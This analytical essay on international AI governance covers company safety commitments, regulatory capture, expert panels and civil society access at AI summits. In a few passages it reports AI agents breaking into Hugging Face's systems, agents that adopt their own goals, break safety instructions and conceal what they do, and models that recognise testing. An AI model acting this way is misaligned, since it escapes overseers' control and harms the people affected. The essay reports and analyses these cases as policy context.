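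Nolan called the two undertakings "safety commitments", but neither would stop a company from releasing anything. Companies also have business reasons to do both. A company that sells a chatbot in India needs to know whether it works in Tamil, and it benefits from studying how customers use it. Like the Seoul text, the commitments include something with a deadline that outsiders can check. According to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture*, companies should publish their usage data by the next summit, so by June 2027 anyone will be able to see which companies have done so, though it will be harder to see what they chose to leave out.

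### Reputation, influence, delay and access

Companies get some credit for a promise as soon as they make it, but carry it out later, if at all. In New Delhi, company leaders joined Narendra Modi on stage to formalise their commitments, according to Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments*. At the earlier Bletchley summit, four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. Six months later, three of them had still not given Britain's institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

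A good reputation also helps a company hire. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down about it, and says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice afterwards. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and thinks customers and the media can have a similar effect, though he has an obvious interest in saying so. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that some recruits name the practice to fit in, which would mislead rivals about how much it matters. Even so, caution probably does help companies hire at present. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, write that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal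 models can no longer be safely released, and that some want to stop training new ones.

Investors' reactions are harder to interpret. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on 30 November 2026, the day the company announced that it had delayed its next model by at least six weeks. The shares had fallen below their initial offering price the week before. One morning's trading cannot isolate the effect of the delay, but shareholders evidently did not panic.

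There is better evidence that promises give companies influence over later rules. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. OpenAI followed, and on 29 September, seventeen days after Anthropic's promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between the American government and the leading companies, recommended similar steps for the whole industry. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that in June Anthropic had already proposed a law requiring the largest developers to publish a safety framework, documentation for high-risk models and a risk report every six months. The Seoul signatories had already promised to publish safety frameworks. By October a bill that Anthropic had written was circulating in Congress. When a company's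 existing practices become law, it already meets most of the requirements, while its competitors have to catch up.

The motive critics mention most is delaying regulation. *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving*, an opinion piece in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, suggests that Amodei's September proposals may be an attempt to pre-empt government regulation just as public pressure for it is growing. Ministers who can point to a signed promise are under less pressure to legislate, and the British government has given this theory some support. When Computer Weekly asked in May 2024 when the government would push for mandatory commitments, a spokesperson replied that "the agreements reached in Seoul today speak for themselves".

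It is doubtful that the promises delayed any law, because the laws faced other obstacles. The British government already feared driving investment away. In the United States, Republicans in Congress had followed President Trump in resisting regulation, according to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Passing weak rules can also hold back strict ones. A proposed federal law, the Frontier AI Act, would override state laws for three years, and Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, quotes a Utah legislator's objection that "three years is a lifetime in AI". The head of an industry association replied that companies need one standard across all fifty states. Amodei instead wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed, which suggests he is not trying to delay regulation.

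Of the possible gains, market access in the host country has the least evidence behind it. Executives who signed in New Delhi appeared beside the prime minister of a vast market, and the testing they promised would make their products suit that market, but India did not publicly make access depend on signing. A government's goodwill certainly has commercial value, though, as two American companies found at home. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, report that informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks. Companies that must negotiate with officials like this have reason to build a record of cooperation beforehand.

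### Holding rivals back

A company that slows down for safety loses ground if its competitors don't. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman complain of this in *People must remain in control of the future*, an OpenAI memo of 30 November 2026. They write that OpenAI makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, and that its pause in training that September came at a "real competitive cost". A promise might solve the problem if all the companies signed it and could rely on each other to keep it.

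The table illustrates the difficulty with invented numbers. Laboratories A and B each choose whether to hold back or race. The first number in each cell is what A gets, and the second is what B gets.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A in either case, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. A joint promise to hold back doesn't change these payoffs.

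Suppose an authority catches a laboratory that races with probability *p* and fines it 4. If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 − 4*p* on average by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 − 4*p* on average by racing. Holding back is better in both cases once *p* is greater than 1/4, because racing gains A exactly 1 before fines whatever B does, and the expected fine of 4*p* has to exceed that gain. With a fine of 2, the authority would have to catch more than half of all breaches. With a fine below 1, even certain detection would not deter racing. A voluntary commitment replaces the fine with embarrassment, so it works only where the embarrassment would seriously harm the laboratory and somebody is likely to notice the breach.

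Real laboratories deal with each other repeatedly, so their promises are more likely to hold. Suppose each laboratory holds back until the other races, and then races from then on. A laboratory that breaks the promise gains 1 in the current round and loses 2 in every later round, so it does better by keeping the promise if it values each round more than a third as much as the one before. But this only works if each laboratory can see what the other is doing. It also fails if a laboratory believes that one decisive lead would end the contest. Amodei thinks AI may soon be able to build its own successors without human help, a process called recursive self-improvement. A company that expected to get there first might not care much about later rounds.

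Events in the autumn of 2026 partly resembled the table. In his second essay, Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial", because leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Google had meanwhile released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). But the rise in Anthropic's share price suggests that holding back alone has a higher payoff than the 0 in the table, at least for a company that sells itself on caution.

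Embedded evaluators are an attempt to raise *p*. Amodei wrote in his September essay that they can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Thezvi thinks the evaluators are useful but have not received an employee's full access, because companies want to protect their trade secrets. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. A contract that size gives an evaluator a reason to avoid annoying its client.

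Companies cannot easily punish each other for breaking promises either. If competitors agree to restrict what they produce and punish any company that breaks the agreement, a court may call it a cartel. The risk is real enough that three lawyers, Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026), have published advice on it in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. A company that wants its rivals restrained therefore has a reason to ask for a law, whatever its other motives.

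### The calls of 30 November 2026

Several laboratories made public statements on the same day, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT. Democrats were due to take control of both houses of Congress five weeks later, which made a federal law more likely and gave the laboratories more reason to argue about its contents.

Amodei's essay asks for a law that would bind only frontier companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out its five parts:

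- Companies would assess risks each time they begin to train a new frontier model or use one internally, as well as when they release it, and would report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a release, a training run or an internal use.
- Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, on the pattern of bank supervision.
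- A much more capable model could not help to build its successors for the first 60 to 90 days, except in safety work.
- Regulators could block models that pass certain capability thresholds without a matching improvement in safety. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, for which Amodei proposes no figures.

Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he argues this because a single company retreating from its voluntary promises is enough to endanger the public. Anthropic has begun to apply parts of his plan to itself in a milder form, with a waiting period of 14 days. Amodei describes the company's measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

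Altman and Brockman asked for less in their memo, proposing shared industry standards on two points. The first is a limit on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, which could rise over time. The second is a series of capability thresholds that a developer may pass only after demonstrating adequate safeguards. OpenAI thinks the most promising basis for the thresholds is perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, combined with other tests. It will publish its own progress on that measure, although the figures are commercially sensitive, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Altman and Brockman did not ask for a law or name anyone to enforce the limits, and they proposed no fine for a breach, though publishing perplexity figures would make one easier to detect.

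Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who had earlier proposed a standards body for the industry, endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. The same week, Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, said there was "no path forward without regulation".

### Is it regulatory capture?

Regulatory capture means rules that come to serve the firms they are meant to restrain. David Sacks, who was President Trump's adviser on AI and now co-chairs his science and technology council, has for over a year accused Anthropic of seeking it. In October 2025 he described a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and in August 2026 he compared federal testing of models to queuing at a driving licence office, as Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) recounts. He repeated the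 charge within hours of Amodei's second essay. He wrote that risk assessments and audits "are fixed costs that big labs can absorb", but that they would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

Sacks's most specific objection is to where Anthropic's bill draws the line between frontier companies and the rest. The bill sets the threshold at 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the calculations used to train a model. That is about a hundredth of what today's leading models need, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Sacks conceded in October that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but said that as written it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

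Anthropic's June proposal addresses the complaint about fixed costs. It would cover only developers that pass the computing threshold and also either earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A start-up with a large model and modest revenue would be exempt. Sacks's word "eventually" still has some force, because a fixed threshold covers more companies each year as computing gets cheaper and companies grow. Anthropic proposed to review the criteria annually and to replace the computing threshold in time with one based on capability. Keeping both the financial test and the review would resolve most of the complaint, but if Congress drops them, Sacks will have been right.

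Safety advocates reply instead that small models can be dangerous too, particularly those that anyone can download and strip of safeguards. On that view, the exemption for small developers is a gap in the law. Closing it would create the burden that Sacks warns about, so this argument doesn't help Anthropic much.

*David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks asked in September why the companies needed Washington's permission to slow down. They don't need it, and Anthropic has since slowed down a little without it. But a company that slows down alone restrains only itself, so those that want the whole field to slow down ask for a law.

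Amodei's position on liability is the best evidence against the charge of regulatory capture. He wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care, even if they obeyed every rule. A company trying to capture its regulator would normally want compliance with the new rules to protect it from lawsuits. Together with his defence of stricter state laws, this position would leave Anthropic more exposed than the industry's usual lobbying position would.

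The October bill is the best evidence for this. It would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to a Politico report quoted by Merchant (2026) in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*. Merchant called the bill "a bad joke". A regulator could seldom prove such a risk before a release. Anthropic did not invent the wording for its own benefit, but chose to copy it from California's existing law. The November essay goes further and would let regulators block training as well as release or use. The version the company's lobbyists defend in 2027 will be better evidence of its aims than either text.

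Some critics doubt that the companies should be designing the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was about to sell shares to the public. Ramzanali and Lenhart accept that laws for a few frontier companies may be necessary, but call them "wholly incomplete" because they leave alone the markets in data, cloud computing and app stores on which AI depends. Such laws could restrain the models but leave most of the large companies' market power intact. Representative Greg Casar wants to go much further. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Amodei, by contrast, considers even a pause "infeasible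 and undesirable".

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) mentions that Anthropic's advocacy has drawn accusations of hype and regulatory capture before. Neither Amodei nor Sacks can settle whether the accusation of capture is true by describing Anthropic's motives, because a company can profit from a rule that also protects the public. The proposed law is meant to restrain rivals, which would also benefit the company commercially. Congress has not passed it, so the charge of capture is still a prediction. Anthropic's part in the drafting supports that charge, though the June thresholds and the liability clause are evidence against it.

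### Companies with other interests

The companies that made the calls of 30 November mostly sell access to models they keep on their own servers. Developers of open-weight models publish their models for anyone to download. They cannot withdraw a model after release or monitor its users, so a rule that relies on monitoring would suit them badly. The American Conservative suggests that open models may be the greatest long-term threat to the business of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the cost of regulation would fall hardest on newcomers. Meta and Mistral signed the Seoul commitments while they were publishing open models. Signing was easy for them because the text lets each company choose its own safeguards, but they might find a regulator's standard test harder to meet.

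Chip makers profit when laboratories race, since each competitor needs more computing power. A cap on computing power would hurt them directly. Amodei prefers thresholds based on capability, but he also wants to block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China and cut off China's remote access to data centres. The laboratories would lose little and gain some protection from Chinese competition, while the chip makers would lose customers. Samsung, which makes both AI models and chips, signed the Seoul text, which did not mention exports.

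Smaller companies mostly share Sacks's suspicion. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, objected that Amodei's plan depends on the regulator but contains nothing to keep the regulator honest. He added that rules only companies with many lawyers can follow let those companies "close the club behind them". In Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation*, Pankit Desai, who runs the Indian cybersecurity firm Sequretek, said that the American laboratories are losing to cheaper Chinese models and want barriers "which they will define". He also pointed out that nobody can enforce a capability threshold until there is an accepted way to measure capability. But some small firms might welcome a federal law, since complying with fifty different state laws is expensive for them too.

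Chinese laboratories have the most mixed interests. Zhipu.ai was among the original signatories at Seoul and did not lose access to chips by signing. A slowdown in the United States would help it and its Chinese competitors close a gap that Amodei puts at six to twelve months or, rarely, more. However, his proposals combine the slowdown with tighter export controls and measures against distillation, the practice of training a model on another model's answers. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the state newspaper *Global Times* described Amodei's September essay as an attempt to preserve American dominance through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Under his proposals, Chinese companies would have to accept both common safety rules and a permanent handicap, and he has not said what they would get in return.

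## How much influence do researchers and civil society have?

Researchers and civil society groups have no vote on a summit text and no models to withhold, so they depend on persuading people who have one or the other. In *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (1992), the political scientist Peter Haas gave the best-known account of how this can work between governments. He defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge relevant to policy. Its members share values, beliefs about what causes the problems in their field, standards for judging whether a claim is valid, and a practical aim for policy.

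Haas's mechanism begins when officials face a problem whose consequences they cannot predict, often after a shock. They cannot tell which policy would serve their country, so they ask experts. If the experts agree, their account of cause and effect determines which options look sensible, and so shapes what governments think they want. Some experts then take posts in ministries and international secretariats, where they keep their influence after the initial alarm has passed. When this happens in several countries at once, governments can converge on a policy without being forced to.

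Haas drew his main evidence from environmental agreements. Mediterranean states agreed in the 1970s to clean up their sea, and he found that the countries where marine scientists had gained a foothold in government went furthest in doing so. The 1987 agreement to cut production of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer also fits his theory, but it has a possible commercial explanation too, because DuPont, the largest producer, expected to sell the substitutes. The theory can still be tested, because it predicts that experts should have little influence where they disagree or where officials already know what they want.

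At the Bletchley summit, Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, acknowledged that there was no consensus on how, when or even whether the risks of AI would play out, according to The Logic's *Countries pledge more AI governance cooperation*. Nearly 30 governments agreed there to set up a scientific network to follow the field. It was not yet clear whether the experts would agree, or whether governments would act on what the experts told them.

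### The International AI Safety Report

Britain commissioned the report that came out of the Bletchley summit, chose Yoshua Bengio to chair it, and houses its secretariat in the UK AI Security Institute, as IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* notes. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* they collectively had "full discretion" over its content.

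Other governments take part through an Expert Advisory Panel, to which each nominates one person. The British government's July 2025 list of panel members for the *International AI Safety Report* includes Mona Nemer, Canada's chief science adviser, and a computer science professor from São Paulo. Australia had not yet nominated anyone. Panel members comment on the drafts and promote the findings at home. However, they gave "technical feedback only" on the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and could not veto any of the text.

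That list refers to 30 nations, but the 2026 edition gives the number as 29. The missing one appears to be the United States. Bengio confirmed to *TIME* that it had declined to back the new edition, although it had backed the first. Because most frontier developers are American, the report has lost the official backing of its most important government audience.

At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, scientists write the reports, but governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. This is slow and sometimes weakens the wording, but a government that has approved a sentence will find it awkward to dispute that sentence in a negotiation. Bengio's writers avoided that interference. As a result, no government has approved any of their findings, so any government can praise the report and ignore it.

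The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, concluded that AI capabilities were rising quickly and that methods for managing the risks were immature. It treated fraud, abusive imagery and biased decisions as established harms, and help with biological weapons or a loss of human control as emerging ones. It noted that experts disagreed widely about how likely a loss of control was.

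The February 2026 edition reported that models can solve very hard mathematical problems but still fail at some simpler tasks. It also reported that several developers had added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Some models had learned to recognise when someone was testing them, which makes a good test result less reassuring. IISD's summary highlights the advice to combine several layers of protection, including tests for dangerous capabilities and incident reporting.

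Experts therefore agree about the direction in which AI is developing and the weakness of the tests, but not about the probability of catastrophe. This partial agreement supports measures that make sense whether or not catastrophe is likely, such as testing and incident reporting. It gives much less support to a halt in development, which is hard to justify unless the danger is both large and likely. Governments have promised roughly the measures on which experts agree, as Haas would predict, but these are also the measures companies find easiest to accept.

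The report does not endorse any particular regulatory approach, so it lacks one feature of Haas's epistemic communities, a shared policy aim. IISD nevertheless says that the report "recommends" layering, which shows how small the difference between describing a measure and endorsing it can be. A minister can still correctly say that the report did not call for a law.

### Did any summit text adopt a finding?

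None of the summit texts cites a finding from the report as the reason for a promise. The ministers' statement at Seoul in May 2024 came closest in substance, recognising that severe risks could come from models that evade human oversight or replicate themselves "without explicit human approval". But the report's interim edition had appeared only days earlier, too late to supply the wording, and the phrase has another possible source, which we discuss below.

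Bengio and his colleagues published the full *International AI Safety Report* less than two weeks before the 2025 Paris summit. The summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (Prime Minister's Office, 2025) lists existing work on AI, including UN resolutions, a UNESCO recommendation, an African Union strategy and the Hiroshima Process, but not the report. The New Delhi Declaration does not contain the word "safety", so it does not cite the report by title either.

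The Paris Call of November 2026 is much closer to the scientists' concerns. The version that Government.nl published lists model misalignment and loss of control as risks, in the researchers' own terms. It lists the Seoul commitments and the Security Council meeting, among other things, as groundwork for the agreement, but not the report or the UN's scientific panel.

AI agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems a few months earlier, and that probably did more to change governments' minds than three editions of a report. In Haas's theory, though, shocks lead officials to consult experts. The break-in might have seemed like an ordinary security failure if researchers had not spent years describing misaligned goals, and the UN's scientific panel set out to explain it as a case of such goals.

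### The UN's scientific panel

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and later appointed its 40 members to three-year terms. The United States and Paraguay voted against the appointments, the Associated Press reported. Secretary-General António Guterres told the panel's first meeting that members serve in a personal capacity under conflict-of-interest rules. In *AI panel races against time* (Guterres, 2026), he also stressed that they are independent of the UN itself. Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel.

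The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before the first Global Dialogue in Geneva. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel's members wrote that policymakers need evidence, but that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. This complicates Haas's account, because uncertainty gives officials a respectable reason to wait as well as a reason to consult experts.

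The panel's first thematic brief followed on 21 September and dealt with the Hugging Face break-in. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises it. Bengio explained that researchers had long warned that people could lose control of an AI system if it had a goal its makers did not intend, the ability to pursue that goal and an environment that let it do so. He said all three had now come together in a real system. The panel's immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. Its more serious worry was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do.

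The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also did not treat its uncertainty about this as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. This careful position was well timed, because Bengio briefed the Security Council two days later, but the United States did not change its position there. It objected to global regulation as such, so no finding about how AI agents behave would answer its objection. Haas's theory allows for this, because officials who already know what they want do not need an epistemic community.

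Other governments were more receptive. On the day the brief appeared, Guterres also welcomed the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", Asianet Newsable reported. Finland and Norway led this 20-country proposal for an international institution, which would convene states when models cross capability thresholds. The Call also asks for mandatory testing before release. The governments must have drafted it before they read the brief, but they could have used the July report. That report found that most countries, including advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. The Call asks that countries in every region have access to scientific capacity and trusted evaluation. The report may have influenced that request, but poorer countries had been asking for help with expertise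 long before the panel existed.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Scientists who want to recommend policy have used private meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which the non-profit Safe AI Forum runs. The meetings bring together Western researchers, including Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and Chinese researchers, including Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin. The first was in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, an English country house, and later ones were in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai.

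In Beijing in March 2024 the participants proposed "red lines" for AI. A system should not copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance", seek power in unauthorised ways, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its makers about its abilities. Two months later, ministers in Seoul also used the words "without explicit human approval" about AI that replicates itself. This is the clearest trace of independent scientists' language in any summit text. It does not prove that the scientists influenced the ministers, because people who test models for companies and governments were already studying self-replication, and the same experts advised several of the parties. Chinese scientists had helped to write the Beijing statement, but China did not endorse the ministers' text.

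| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel | International Dialogues on AI Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | Britain, after Bletchley | UN General Assembly | Scientists and a non-profit |
| Who chooses the experts | Britain chose the chair, who leads the writers; governments nominate advisers | The General Assembly appoints 40 members | The organisers invite them |
| Who controls the text | The writers | The members, without UN review | The people who sign it |
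| Subject | Risks of general-purpose AI | Benefits, risks and effects of AI outside the military | Extreme risks |
| Does it recommend policy? | No | No | Yes |

Two of the three bodies have official standing but are not allowed to recommend policy, and the scientists who do recommend it lack that standing. Haas's epistemic communities had official standing and could also recommend policy. The three bodies are not fully independent, since Bengio chairs or co-chairs two of them and takes part in the third. When all three warn of loss of control, governments should therefore give the warning less weight than they would give three separate opinions.

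Chinese researchers also work through a channel closer to their government, the World Internet Conference, for which Zeng and colleagues wrote a report in 2025. Several Western academics, including Wendy Hall of Southampton, contributed to it, as did staff of the Chinese developer MiniMax. The report calls for a system centred on the UN, which is also Beijing's official position. A government will listen more readily to a group this close to it, but will learn less if the group repeats the government's own view.

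### What researchers have to gain

Researchers have interests too, because their work needs money and governments and companies supply much of it. Canada's $150 million for Bengio's work on safer AI is a large sum for a researcher, but the Canadian government is putting more than ten times as much, $1.6 billion, into the AI company Cohere, according to Global News. Funding a famous scientist is a fairly cheap way for a minister to show concern for safety. When reporters asked whether Canada was leading international efforts on AI, its AI minister, Evan Solomon, cited the investment in Bengio as an example, Karadeglija reported.

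Researchers who study frontier models also need the developers' permission. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) found that companies' terms of use could expose independent testers to account suspension or legal action, and asked companies to promise to protect good-faith research. The UN panel similarly has no power to make experts from frontier laboratories and safety institutes engage with it, though Guterres encouraged them to.

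Job prospects can also affect what researchers say. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson reported in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023) that about 70 per cent of new AI doctorates went into industry in 2020, up from 21 per cent in 2004. A researcher who may apply to a laboratory next year has some reason not to offend it, but it is less clear which way this biases their views of the risk. Several laboratories employ large safety teams, so a young researcher can improve their prospects by stressing the dangers those teams study, whereas stressing concentrated market power might help them less.

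Warning about extreme risk attracts public attention, as critics of such warnings often point out, and so does dismissing the warnings. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, is among the best-known sceptics of the dangers that worry the other two. These incentives are a reason to seek several independent sources, and members who declare their interests, more than a reason to reject any one scientist's claims.

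### Do extreme risks crowd out present harms?

The oldest dispute among researchers and campaigners is about which harms the summits should discuss. Just before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners signed an open letter calling the summit a missed opportunity. The Trades Union Congress, Britain's federation of trade unions, helped organise the letter. The signatories objected that a closed meeting was focusing on speculative dangers while AI was already affecting people's jobs, benefits and treatment by the police, and that AI companies had better access than the people affected.

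Worrying about an AI catastrophe does not seem to distract the public from AI's immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), with experiments on more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. People who read headlines about catastrophe became more worried about it, but no less worried about bias or misinformation. However, the experiments measured attitudes, while the complaint is about summit agendas. A two-day summit has a limited number of sessions, so discussing catastrophe could still leave less time for other harms.

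The New Delhi summit is a better test of whether extreme risks crowd out present harms, because its declaration left out risk altogether and so should have had room for those harms. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, praise the declaration's attention to access and sovereignty but find that it falls short on human rights. Investment and growth took most of the space, and neither the campaigners focused on extreme risks nor those focused on present harms got what they wanted.

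The UN panel avoids an argument about priorities by covering all the disputed risks. Its July report included loss of control, sexual abuse imagery, AI's effects on mental health, and translation errors that can affect medical treatment. But officials with limited budgets will eventually want to know what to do first, and the panel's mandate does not extend to advising them on that.

### "Granted", not "negotiated"

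Hickok and colleagues describe a "participation paradox" in which organisers invite civil society groups to speak on more and more panels but seldom let them help set the agenda or decide the outcome. Few groups took part at Bletchley. The organisers of the 2025 Paris summit set up a steering committee and working groups that included outsiders, with variable effect, but restricted access to the main summit. They also held an official consultation of civil society and experts in October 2024, which ENS-PSL's *News and events* lists among its institute's activities.

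India went further by putting civil society sessions on the official programme, accrediting events before the summit and admitting the public. But the organisers did not let civil society attend on the day Modi spoke to an audience that included heads of state and company executives. Hickok and colleagues conclude that the terms of inclusion "weren't negotiated; they were granted". In their view, the lasting image was of the prime minister holding hands with technology executives, all men and mostly American.

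The authors have a stake in this, since they organised a side event in New Delhi for more than 400 people and want groups like theirs to have a larger role. Their evidence on access is specific and easy to check, but their evidence on influence is weaker because they do not compare groups' requests with the final texts. They credit wider participation with helping to bring equity and sovereignty into the discussions, but the Indian government had its own reasons to raise both subjects.

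Part of the trouble is that the summits have no permanent staff. Switzerland was confirmed as the 2027 host only at the New Delhi summit, and the United Arab Emirates has announced that it will host in 2028, but nobody has confirmed this. A small organisation in Nairobi that must raise the air fare often cannot cope with such short notice, though a ministry can. Hickok and colleagues fear that fewer groups from poorer countries will get to the Geneva summit.

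Organisers have a reasonable case for small meetings. The British government wanted a focused discussion at Bletchley and held separate events beforehand with bodies such as the Royal Society and the Alan Turing Institute. Ministers and executives speak more freely in front of fewer people, and a short guest list takes less time to negotiate, which mattered when China's invitation was already in dispute. The results offer some support for this case. About 50 participants in November 2026 produced a text that mentions loss of control, while the text from a summit with 300,000 visitors never mentions risk.

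But the same two meetings show that a summit's size does not determine how much say outsiders get. India's summit was enormous but kept them away from the leaders, while four civil society organisations signed the declaration at the small Paris meeting. A host can invite many campaigners and still leave the drafting to diplomats. Outsiders need to see a draft while officials can still change it, which requires only a few seats or an email.

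### Four signatures on the Paris Call

*Prime Minister of Canada* lists the signatories for the four civil society organisations: Yoshua Bengio for LawZero, Henry Papadatos for SaferAI, Nicolas Miailhe for AI Safety Connect and Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde for Ifri. They signed the same text as presidents and chief executives, an opportunity no earlier summit had offered such groups.

The text gives the four very little to do. It commits "policy makers, researchers and developers" to build a common framework for evaluation and to share information, so those promises cover the four as researchers. It has separate passages for policymakers and developers but none for civil society. The four also gained no right to inspect anyone else's compliance. Even their status is uncertain. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes LawZero as one of the research groups "supporting" the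 declaration, and the Dutch government's list omits all four.

Signing may still have been sensible. The declaration promises more independent evaluation. SaferAI already rates companies on how they manage risk, so it could help shape the new framework and would probably find more demand for its work. France could present the text as one that independent experts took seriously. LawZero's position is the most awkward, because it signed alongside a government that funds Bengio's research. Bengio had called for such measures long before he received the funding, so there is no reason to think that Canada bought his signature, but an outsider cannot easily separate his scientific judgement from his interests as head of an organisation.

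The French Centre for AI Safety, CeSIA, is not on the Canadian list of signatories and told reporters that the declaration lacked teeth. Stanciuc notes that it contains no shared risk limits. In September 2025 CeSIA helped organise the Global Call for AI Red Lines, in which more than 200 prominent people, including Bengio, asked governments to agree on such limits by the end of 2026. The Paris Call came seven weeks before that deadline. Bengio signed it anyway, presumably because he thought a weak agreement that included the companies was worth having.

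Three of the four signatories work on AI safety and the fourth on foreign policy. None is a trade union, consumer body or human rights organisation, the groups that had complained about Bletchley three years earlier.

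## What do security agencies want, and what do they keep out?

Unlike civil society groups, which have spent three years asking for a place at the summits, security agencies seldom need one because they can advise their governments in private. Three kinds of agency do this, and their interests differ.

Cyber-defence agencies, such as Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the United States' Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and France's ANSSI, protect their countries' networks. They want warning of attacks, and early access to any model that can find flaws in software, so that defenders can repair the flaws before attackers use them. An attack that works on a hospital in Lyon will often work on one in Osaka, so these agencies benefit from sharing information. This makes them the easiest of the three kinds of agency to bring into an agreement.

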